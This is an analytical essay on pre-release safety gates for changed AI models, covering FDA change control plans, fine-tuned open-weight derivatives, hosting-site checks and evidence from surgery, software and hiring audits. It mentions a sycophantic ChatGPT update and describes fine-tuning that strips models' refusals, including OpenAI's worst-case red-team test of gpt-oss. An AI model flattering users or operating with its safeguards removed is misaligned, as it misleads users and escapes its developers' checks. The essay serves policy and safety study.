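| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retrains it to detect more of them, as planned, and it passes | No |
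| The same software | Uses the same images to train it to detect collapsed lungs too, with equal accuracy | Yes, because the plan did not include this |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Makes a planned change but tests it against a different reference standard from the one promised | Yes, because the test changed |
| Intensive-care monitor | Finds that the retrained model can predict a crisis before it starts, and wants to advertise this | Yes, because it is a new use |

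A model change triggers a new review if it departs from what the company agreed with the FDA, regardless of how much compute it used. Similarly, whether a change is a "substantial modification" under European law depends on what the original assessment covered.

### One update from data to release

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its original test used scans from 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, it detected 41% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and left 87% of the others unflagged (its specificity). A panel of five experts working without biopsies had a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 96%.

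The FDA disagreed with how Imvaria set the pass marks for Fibresolve. The company compared the device's sensitivity with that of the experts, who missed many cases because they applied strict criteria, but compared its specificity with a fixed figure of 80%. This favoured the device on both measures. The FDA still saw "a small probable benefit" and authorised Fibresolve, but it required a further study after release, partly because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018.

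Imvaria applied to add a change control plan on 30 June 2025, according to the FDA's public database. The plan that FDA (2025) cleared on 7 November allows a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs besides the scan. Each changed version must perform at least about as well as before, by the same statistical standards as in the original test. The review took 130 days. Without such a plan, a company that retrained its model every three months would need to start a new review before the last one had finished, so reviewing the plan once saves a lot of time.

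*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under the plan. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. The company trained a second model on the scans used to develop the first, adding patients' age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the lungs can expel. It had these details for 63% of the training cases. The updated product combines both models but uses only the original when these details are missing.

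Imvaria then tested the update on the same 300 patients as before, none of whom were in the training data. Sensitivity had to be above 30% and specificity above 80%. Neither could fall more than 10 percentage points below the original's, after allowing for chance.

| Measure | Original | Updated | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
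| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed because the lower ends of the intervals are well above −10. The updated model detected three more of the 83 patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the test is good evidence that retraining did no serious damage but weak evidence that it helped.

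The update could have failed with similar results. Suppose it had missed four of the 34 patients the original detected and found no new ones. By a rough calculation, its measured sensitivity would have been 4.8 points lower than the original's, and the true drop could plausibly have been up to about 9 points, still within the 10-point margin. But it would have detected only 30 of 83 patients, or 36%, which in so small a group is not clearly above the fixed minimum of 30%. The minimum would have stopped an update that passed the comparison with the original, which is a good reason for a gate to use both.

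If the changed model passes the test that the FDA approved in advance, the company records the change in its quality system, updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new version. The company judges the result itself, and the FDA does not check it before the release. When the company next makes a submission for the device, it should summarise the changes, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

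The plan also left weaknesses in the test. Reusing the same patients made the comparison fair but did not address the FDA's concern about old scans. Only 137 of the 300 patients had scans thin enough for the device's authorised use. For them, the update's specificity was 84.5%, but the lower end of the interval was 76%, so the true figure could well be below the 80% pass mark. If Imvaria keeps testing new versions on these patients and choosing the best, some will eventually pass by luck.

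### Evidence from recalls

Nobody seems to have published a count of devices with change control plans, although the FDA's database shows whether a clearance includes one. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026. About 96% went through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The route does not require a prospective trial in patients.

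The best-known evidence on outcomes concerns the initial review rather than later updates. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls in total, 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

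Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no test on either existing patient data or new patients, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The figure is adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. The study is observational, so it cannot show that validation prevents recalls. Companies that test carefully may also build better devices, and people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, an even stronger association. Lee and colleagues also relied on public summaries, so they may have counted some tested devices as untested. They left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, such as the quiet replacement of a badly retrained model.

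*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that the link between clinical studies and fewer recalls may be weaker than the earlier study indicated. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. But products that combine software with hardware had more than four times the recall hazard of software alone. For a typical combined product with no reported problems, the estimated one-year recall risk was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they are not independent evidence.

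Neither study compares devices with and without change control plans, so it is unknown whether the plans have made retraining safer. The findings still matter because each plan compares later versions with the original. If nobody tested the original properly, an update can match it and still be poor. Even an accurate device may not improve patients' health, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that very few cleared devices have been tested for this.

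### How much would work for language models

The FDA is still deciding how to handle devices built on generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants it refined (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The agency has received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. An international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for other countries that want to adopt change control plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

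One obstacle to using such plans for general-purpose models is that harm is difficult to measure. Imvaria had surgical tissue from 94.7% of its test patients, so it could be fairly sure who had the disease. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement, and automatic judges frequently give different verdicts. If changing the judge can move a model's score by 10 points, a pass mark of "no more than 10 points worse" is a poor test of whether the model has become more harmful.

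A device also has a stated use, which limits what its maker has to test. The FDA authorised Fibresolve only for adults over 22 with suspected lung disease, and only for use by clinicians qualified to treat them. A general chatbot has no such limit, because people ask it about anything. If retraining gives an intensive-care monitor an unexpected ability, the company can leave that ability out of the product until the FDA has reviewed it, but chatbot users may discover a new ability on the day of release, even if the developer hasn't advertised it.

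Plans also depend on companies and officials foreseeing what could go wrong. The FDA asks companies to test functions that a change might affect indirectly, but emergent misalignment means that these could include almost everything a language model does. If OpenAI had written a plan for GPT-4o in early 2025, it probably would not have included a pass mark for sycophancy.

The method works much better for a fine-tuned model with one job. Suppose a bank retrains its customer-service chatbot every month. Its plan could allow new transcripts as training data but not a new base model or the ability to move money. The plan could specify the test questions, how answers are judged and the number of runs, and require that the rate of harmful answers be no more than two percentage points above the original version's. It could also limit how often the chatbot refuses ordinary requests. Any change outside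 the plan would need a new review.

Such a plan could replace the vague triggers in California's and China's rules. The company would still propose the trigger, but a regulator would have to accept it before the company knew whether its next update would pass.

A regulator can approve changes in advance only if it also approves the original model. China already approves models, so it could fairly easily add change control plans to its filings. No American agency routinely authorises general-purpose language models. A developer in the United States could still write a change control plan, but it could abandon the plan after a bad result unless a contract or a new law made it binding.

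## Fine-tuned copies of openly released models

The FDA knows which company makes a medical device and can hold it to an agreed plan for changes. Nobody has similar control over an open-weight model, because people can retrain it on a rented or home computer and publish the result under a new name, and no provider can stop them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. Users can easily switch off any filter that comes with the model, and the developer cannot monitor use, cut off a customer or withdraw a bad version. For example, OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in 2025 and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Blame is also harder to assign when one person fine-tunes a model that someone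 else has already fine-tuned. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), about 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face are of models at least two steps removed from the original.

### How many copies there are

The number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or by roughly 2,500 a day, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 from Google's models. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), and may be including copies hosted elsewhere.

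Some of these derivatives are only copies of a model compressed to run on smaller machines. Most repositories also get little use. About 85.6% of models have only ever had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads.

### What the descriptions say about safety

Uploaders usually describe a model on a page called a model card. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 fine-tuned versions of four small open-weight models. They searched the cards for words related to fine-tuning or safety and kept the 1,298 that matched. A language model then judged whether each remaining card documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety aims or measures.

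| Base model | Fine-tuned versions | Cards that mention safety | Share of all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 60 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 41 | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 549 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 324 | 36 | 11.1% |
| Total | 2,688 | 147 | 5.5% |

Among the 1,298 cards that passed the keyword search, the share was about 11%. Even the 5.5% figure overstates how many uploaders offer reassurance about safety, because some of the "safety" notes describe removing the model's refusals. But some developers may have tested their models without saying so, and the judge was a small model that could have misread cards. For derivatives of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 9.7%.

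Popular models appear to be better documented. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found safety information for 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. But their keyword list was broad. Its entries for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers include any word beginning with "capabilit", which might appear in a card only to advertise the model's coding.

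### Testing the worst case before publication

A developer can reliably stop an open-weight release only before the first upload, which is why the Commons committee singled out irreversible releases for special safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran an unusual test, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

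They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

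| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Specialist questions, with a web browser | Hacking-competition puzzles, with a terminal and a browser |
| Effect | Clear improvement, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse | Little or no improvement |
| Compared with o3 | Slightly ahead on one internal test and behind on the others; about equal on an outside group's tests | Level or behind |
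| Compared with the open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field even after this training. OpenAI then published the weights.

This kind of test can cover thousands of derivatives at once. If a well-funded team using OpenAI's own training methods cannot make a model dangerous, a hobbyist is unlikely to. But the result is reliable only if the simulated attack is as strong as a real one could be. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and their tools simple, and that they did not add back the hazardous documents OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Training methods also improve after publication, while copies of the weights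 remain in circulation.

The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune those models and so probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. However, comparing each release with its predecessors is a weak safeguard by itself. If each of ten releases scored three points higher on a dangerous task than the one before, every step would look small, but the total rise would be 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk too.

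A law could go further and require safeguards to survive fine-tuning, but developers do not yet know how to meet that standard. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training when outside teams test them. Even if a model's safeguards resisted thousands of steps, removing them might cost an attacker only tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data may work better, because an attacker would then have to supply the missing knowledge. Several experiments support this, although Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect from halving some of the biology data for gpt-oss.

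Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of hostile fine-tuning before release. They also suggest releasing models in stages. A developer could first offer access to a limited group and look for unexpected uses while it still controls the weights.

OpenAI's study did not test for accidental damage from fine-tuning. A housing office could fine-tune gpt-oss on its correspondence and end up with a model that gives tenants harmful advice, even though nobody could turn that model into a useful weapons adviser. No developer could test in advance for every use people might make of its model.

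### A check at the hosting site

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk of certain kinds of misuse, and the company can remove material or suspend accounts. The policy requires these precautions but does not require uploaders to pass a particular test.

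Enforcement has been patchy. In a letter of 30 July 2026, posted on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan summarised an investigation by the watchdog AI Forensics. It found that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing apps on Hugging Face readily undressed a clothed woman in a photograph. Of nearly 500 apps in a separate review, 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked users' requests. Hugging Face had reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan output across the whole platform, and Hassan asked it to explain why. People use these apps through Hugging Face's own website, so the company has more control over them than over a model that someone downloads.

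Automatic checks at upload have a precedent. The Australian eSafety Commissioner's guide *Hugging Face* notes that a security company scans models on the site for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading. Unlike a scan for malicious code, a safety evaluation has to run the model and judge its answers. If the upload is only a small LoRA add-on, the site must first combine it with the right base model.

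At 2,500 new repositories a day, the hypothetical $5,000 test described earlier would cost $12.5 million a day. An automated test at $1 a model would cost only $2,500 a day, but it would probably miss many models that a careful audit would catch. If nearly all uploads were acceptable, a 1% false alarm rate would also wrongly block about 25 a day, and someone would have to review the appeals.

Many uploads don't need this test. One of the most-downloaded models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts text into numbers for search engines and similar software, so it cannot answer a harmful request. A site would need different tests for different kinds of model, and would have to check that uploaders had not chosen the wrong category to avoid a test.

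Testing only models that pass 200 downloads would exempt about 85.6% of models, including most hobbyists' work. But a model would already be public by the time it was tested, so the test could not prevent its release. Testing would still help against accidental damage, which generally affects more people as a model becomes more popular. It would help much less against a model built for fraud, because a few determined users can do a lot of harm.

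Users can also move blocked models to another site. Civitai, another model-sharing platform, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media reported that users then copied them to Hugging Face in an organised effort to preserve them. Many of the files were LoRA add-ons, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A failed check is therefore less likely to stop a release, and a legal duty would have to cover all the large hosting sites. Even then, people could share files privately.

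### The business that puts the model to use

A business that offers a fine-tuned model to customers is usually easier for a regulator to find than an anonymous uploader. The business also knows what the model is for and can test it with the filters, documents and languages that customers will encounter. China already places its filing duty on these businesses.

A deployer can use some existing tools instead of building them all. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a software library that combines safety tests with repair methods and filters. The library uses several tests because, according to the paper, a single safety benchmark is unreliable. theCUBE Research advises businesses to test compressed versions of a model separately, since they may behave differently from the original.

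Hacker and Holweg recommend comparing the new version with the original. Open weights make this easier because the original remains available as long as someone keeps a copy.

But the deployer often knows little about how the fine-tuner trained the model. In Han and Takahashi's survey, only 362 of the 2,688 derivatives, about 13%, had cards documenting the training data. Most deployers would therefore have to choose their test questions without the training data that helped Egler and colleagues' auditing agent. A business might reasonably refuse to use a model without this information, which would give uploaders a reason to provide it.

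A duty on deployers does not cover people who run a model privately on their own computers. This gap seems acceptable for accidental damage, because it exempts private experiments and concentrates testing on models that affect customers, but it is serious when the person running the model is planning an attack.

### Safety cards

Chae and colleagues propose a standard form for passing safety information from one developer to the next. Their safety card records where a model came from, how developers trained it to behave safely, how it responded to attempts at misuse, and what nobody has tested. It applies only to one release. Someone who fine-tunes the model should then:

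- retest its safety, at least by spot-checking the most important scenarios, even if the change seems minor
- add the new training to the model's history
- state which parts of the old card still hold and which need a new evaluation.

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer patients' questions. The new model's card could keep the account of how the base model was made, give new test results for medical advice, and warn that the old results on resistance to manipulation may no longer apply. Even if the clinic could not afford to repeat every test, the next developer would know which ones to run first.

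The card is incomplete as a release gate. It has a trigger, a responsible party and a record, but it has no pass mark and nobody decides whether the model may be released. A developer could report that fine-tuning had cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 95% to 40% and still publish the model. The card also makes numerical benchmarks optional, because Chae and colleagues consider a model's history more important. History alone can be a poor guide, since Fraser and colleagues found clear differences in safety between models that differed only in their random seed.

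Licences could give model cards some legal force. Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0, the most common licence for open-weight models, so that the model card stays with the weights and the licence includes rules on acceptable use. Of the 500 models they studied, 61.4% have permissive open-source licences, which leave little room for such rules. Chae and colleagues accept that developers would struggle to detect violations and to sue across borders, so they also suggest outside audits, verification by hosting sites, and removal of models that people repeatedly misuse.

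The scheme is voluntary, and uploaders who now say nothing about safety have little reason to fill in a long form. Hugging Face could require a short version before publication and accept "not tested" as an answer. A hobbyist could complete it in a few minutes, and a business would get a clear warning. The form should also be readable by software, as Chae and colleagues suggest, because theCUBE Research reports that AI agents are beginning to search for and download models themselves.

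### The case for leaving open models alone

Supporters of open models see openness as a source of safety. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to inspect and modify a model, keep data private, and control how it runs. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that open development "decentralizes power" and lets more people examine and prevent harm, although it concedes that openness means less control over risk. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

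A badly designed safety check would obstruct that research. Fraser and colleagues, and Han and Takahashi, did much of their work on open-weight models, and some of the models they tested were unsafe. If a hosting site deleted every model that failed a safety test, researchers would lose examples they need to study the problem. For some failures, it would be better to label the model or restrict access to it.

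Competition is another concern. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want to keep the weights of the most capable models private, but they acknowledge that open weights reduce dependence on a few large providers and help people adapt models to neglected languages. A compulsory test would burden volunteers doing that work the most, and large companies would face fewer rivals. This is a strong argument against testing every upload, but a much weaker one against testing a model that a business offers to thousands of customers.

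Opponents of compulsory checks also argue that criminals would ignore them. They are right that a person who deliberately removes a model's refusals will not submit it for testing, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. A rule for downstream developers would mainly affect people willing to obey it, but those people can still cause harm by accident.

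For deliberate misuse, the remaining choice is whether to publish the weights at all. Toh and Jain propose three levels of access. Small educational models would be open to everyone, more capable ones would come with tighter controls, and the most capable would be available only to vetted organisations, which could not download them. They argue that evaluating a base model reveals little about its derivatives, because people can remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI partly addressed this by testing gpt-oss after such an attack, but the result also supports their concern, since the model's refusals almost disappeared.

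The US government's telecommunications agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. That was reasonable for the models of the time. Wallace and colleagues warned a year later that even small open models might eventually reach High capability. If monitoring shows that a published model has reached that level, a new restriction could limit further distribution but would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

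## What compulsory checks achieved in surgery, software and hiring

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing AI developers who must pass a safety check before release with developers who need not. Researchers have studied required checks in surgery, software engineering and hiring. Their results range from a large fall in deaths to a law under which few employers published anything.

### The first checklist study

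In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. Staff go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, they confirm who the patient is and where to operate, check that any antibiotics were given in the previous hour, introduce themselves by name and role, and count the needles and sponges.

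*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist over a week to a month, and another 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

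A before-and-after study has no control group, so anything else that changed at the same time might explain the improvement. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this risk. They could not rule out the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is studying them, but the results held whether or not an observer was in the room.

Results at individual hospitals suggest that the fall in complications had more than one cause. At the hospital where complications fell most, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Timely antibiotics prevent infections, so the drop in infections is easy to explain. At another hospital, 94% of patients already received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, and the checklist hardly changed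 that share. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, perhaps because of better teamwork, extra attention or luck.

The hospitals also got a lot of help. Each had a local project leader, backing from management, a full-time data collector, a visit from the lead researchers and, before starting, a report on its own weak points.

### What happened when Ontario required it

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change.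 Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

The checklist may still have reduced deaths. A fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the second period. The statistics are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. They rule out an effect as large as the one in the eight-city study, where deaths fell by almost half.

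Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was half that of the eight pilot hospitals, and about 60% of its operations were on patients who went home the same day. In the pilot hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either.

The main dispute is whether staff in Ontario's hospitals really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from summer 2010 onwards. Lucian Leape of Harvard found such figures hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The province did not require team training before reporting began, and more than a third of the hospitals started using a checklist in April 2010, the first month the published figures cover. Many seem to have adopted it because they would soon have to report how often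 they used it.

Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use of the checklist may explain their result, and cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell sharply among patients whose checklist was complete, but not among the rest. But teams are more likely to skip steps in an emergency, when the patient is also more likely to die, so this comparison probably exaggerates the checklist's benefit.

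Some of the Ontario evidence also counts against blaming the staff. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had run some educational programme. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than those that adopted it late. Urbach and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies may have overstated the benefit, partly because a hospital that sees an improvement is more likely to publish it.

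### Norway and South Carolina

The biggest weakness of the before-and-after studies was that care might have been improving anyway. A Norwegian trial addressed this by introducing the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, 2015). If care was improving for some other reason, the specialties still waiting for the checklist should have improved too.

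With the checklist, complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4% of operations. Staff completed all three parts of it 73.4% of the time, and the complication rate in those operations was 11.5%. The later period of the trial had many more orthopaedic cases, but after adjusting for this and other differences, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist. That estimate leaves out 820 operations in which staff skipped some or all of the checklist, so it may somewhat overstate the benefit. The trial is still the best evidence here that the checklist itself prevents harm, although it involved only two hospitals and the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance.

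South Carolina tried to get the same benefit statewide through a voluntary programme, which offered hospitals shared training and help in changing how teams worked, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. Mathias (2017) reports that 14 hospitals took part and that their death rate after surgery fell by 22% relative to the state's other hospitals. Atul Gawande, who helped design the checklist, concluded that it would not save lives if teams treated it "as just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017).

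| Place | How hospitals came to use the list | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cities | As pilot sites, with training and visits | Before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Ontario | The province made them publish how often they used it | Before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Norway | In a trial, with standard lectures and materials | Five specialties starting in random order | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant |
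| South Carolina | By joining a voluntary support programme | 14 hospitals against 44 others | 3.38% to 2.84%; others 3.5% to 3.71% |

The studies counted different operations, so the death rates are comparable only within a row.

The table does not show that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones fail. The South Carolina hospitals that chose to join and finished a demanding programme may have been improving anyway. The recall figures for AI medical devices have the same problem, because companies that test carefully may also build better products. Scotland introduced the checklist in every acute hospital as part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, reports that one study there found a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement. The checklist's effect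 cannot be separated from that of the rest of the programme, but the result suggests that universal adoption can work when hospitals get more than a reporting form.

The Ontario result is a warning about rules that only require AI developers to declare that they ran a test. A developer could truthfully report testing 98% of its fine-tuned models even if it used too few questions or ignored the answers.

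The comparison with surgery overstates what checks can achieve in AI, because problems found in a model can be harder to fix. If a nurse notices that a patient hasn't been given antibiotics, someone can give them within minutes, and they are known to work. A developer whose fine-tuned model fails a safety test may have no dependable remedy, since the same patch can make one model safer and another more harmful. The nearest equivalent to the antibiotics is probably a step during training, such as mixing in examples of refusals. A checklist could prompt developers to take that step before the model is finished.

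### Approval boards in software companies

Many companies require a manager or a committee, often called a change advisory board, to approve changes to important software before programmers release them. This is much closer to a release gate than a surgical checklist is, because the board can block a release.

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a long-running research programme that is now part of Google, surveys people who work in software about how their teams release changes. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported in *Accelerate* (2018) that surveyed teams that needed approval from outside the team released less often and took longer to get each change to users and to restore service after a failure. Their changes caused failures just as often as other teams' changes did. DORA's 2019 report again found no sign that more formal approval was linked to fewer failures.

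The researchers have a plausible explanation. A board that meets every week or two sees a written description of a change to a complicated system, and its members often know less about it than the people who wrote the change. Waiting for the board also encourages teams to combine changes into larger releases, which makes faults harder to trace.

These surveys show which practices go together, but not which one causes the other. A company with fragile old software may have set up a board because its releases kept failing. Comparing it with a company that never needed a board would make the board look useless even if it had prevented some failures. Respondents also report their own teams' performance, and people who answer surveys about modern software practices may not be typical of the industry.

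DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change before it joins the shared code, and that automated tests run on every change and reject bad ones. The colleague's review still stops one person from releasing a change alone, which is a common reason for having a change approval board. Boards could then spend their time coordinating teams and improving the process.

Much of this applies well to fine-tuning. It supports running a short, fixed safety test after every change and agreeing on the test in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, instead of holding a new review for each update.

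But the surveys are weak evidence against outside testing of AI models. Reading a description of a change, as a review board does, is very different from running a model and looking for harmful answers. "Outside" in the surveys usually means outside the team, and often still within the company, so the findings have little bearing on independent testers with no stake in the launch date. A bad software change also typically causes an outage or a fault that someone notices and reverses. A bad model update can be harder to notice or reverse. ChatGPT users liked the sycophantic update of April 2025 in trials, and nobody can reverse the release of open weights.

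Peer review has limits here too. OpenAI's checks before that update were roughly what DORA recommends, and they did not stop it.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Hiring is the closest of the three comparisons because a law already requires tests of automated systems. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

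The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

**Impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most-selected group**

If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can report a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

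For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audit results a few months after the law took effect. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

Wright and colleagues could not conclude from this that employers were widely disobeying the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one be covered, depending on how each describes its own decisions. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided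 that its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The results that employers did publish were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer posted a report with two low ratios but took it down before the students began looking.

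An employer has a rational motive for staying silent. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports.

### When the inspectors were inspected

The city enforced the law mainly by waiting for complaints, although applicants rarely know what software has assessed them or whether the law covers it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

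The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 possible violations. A lack of expertise does not fully explain the difference, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money and staff under a commissioner with a background in federal enforcement, though this concerns its work in general, not this law specifically.

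Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is making employers consider what their tools do. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That removes any bias in the software, but applicants are now judged by human reviewers whose bias nobody has measured.

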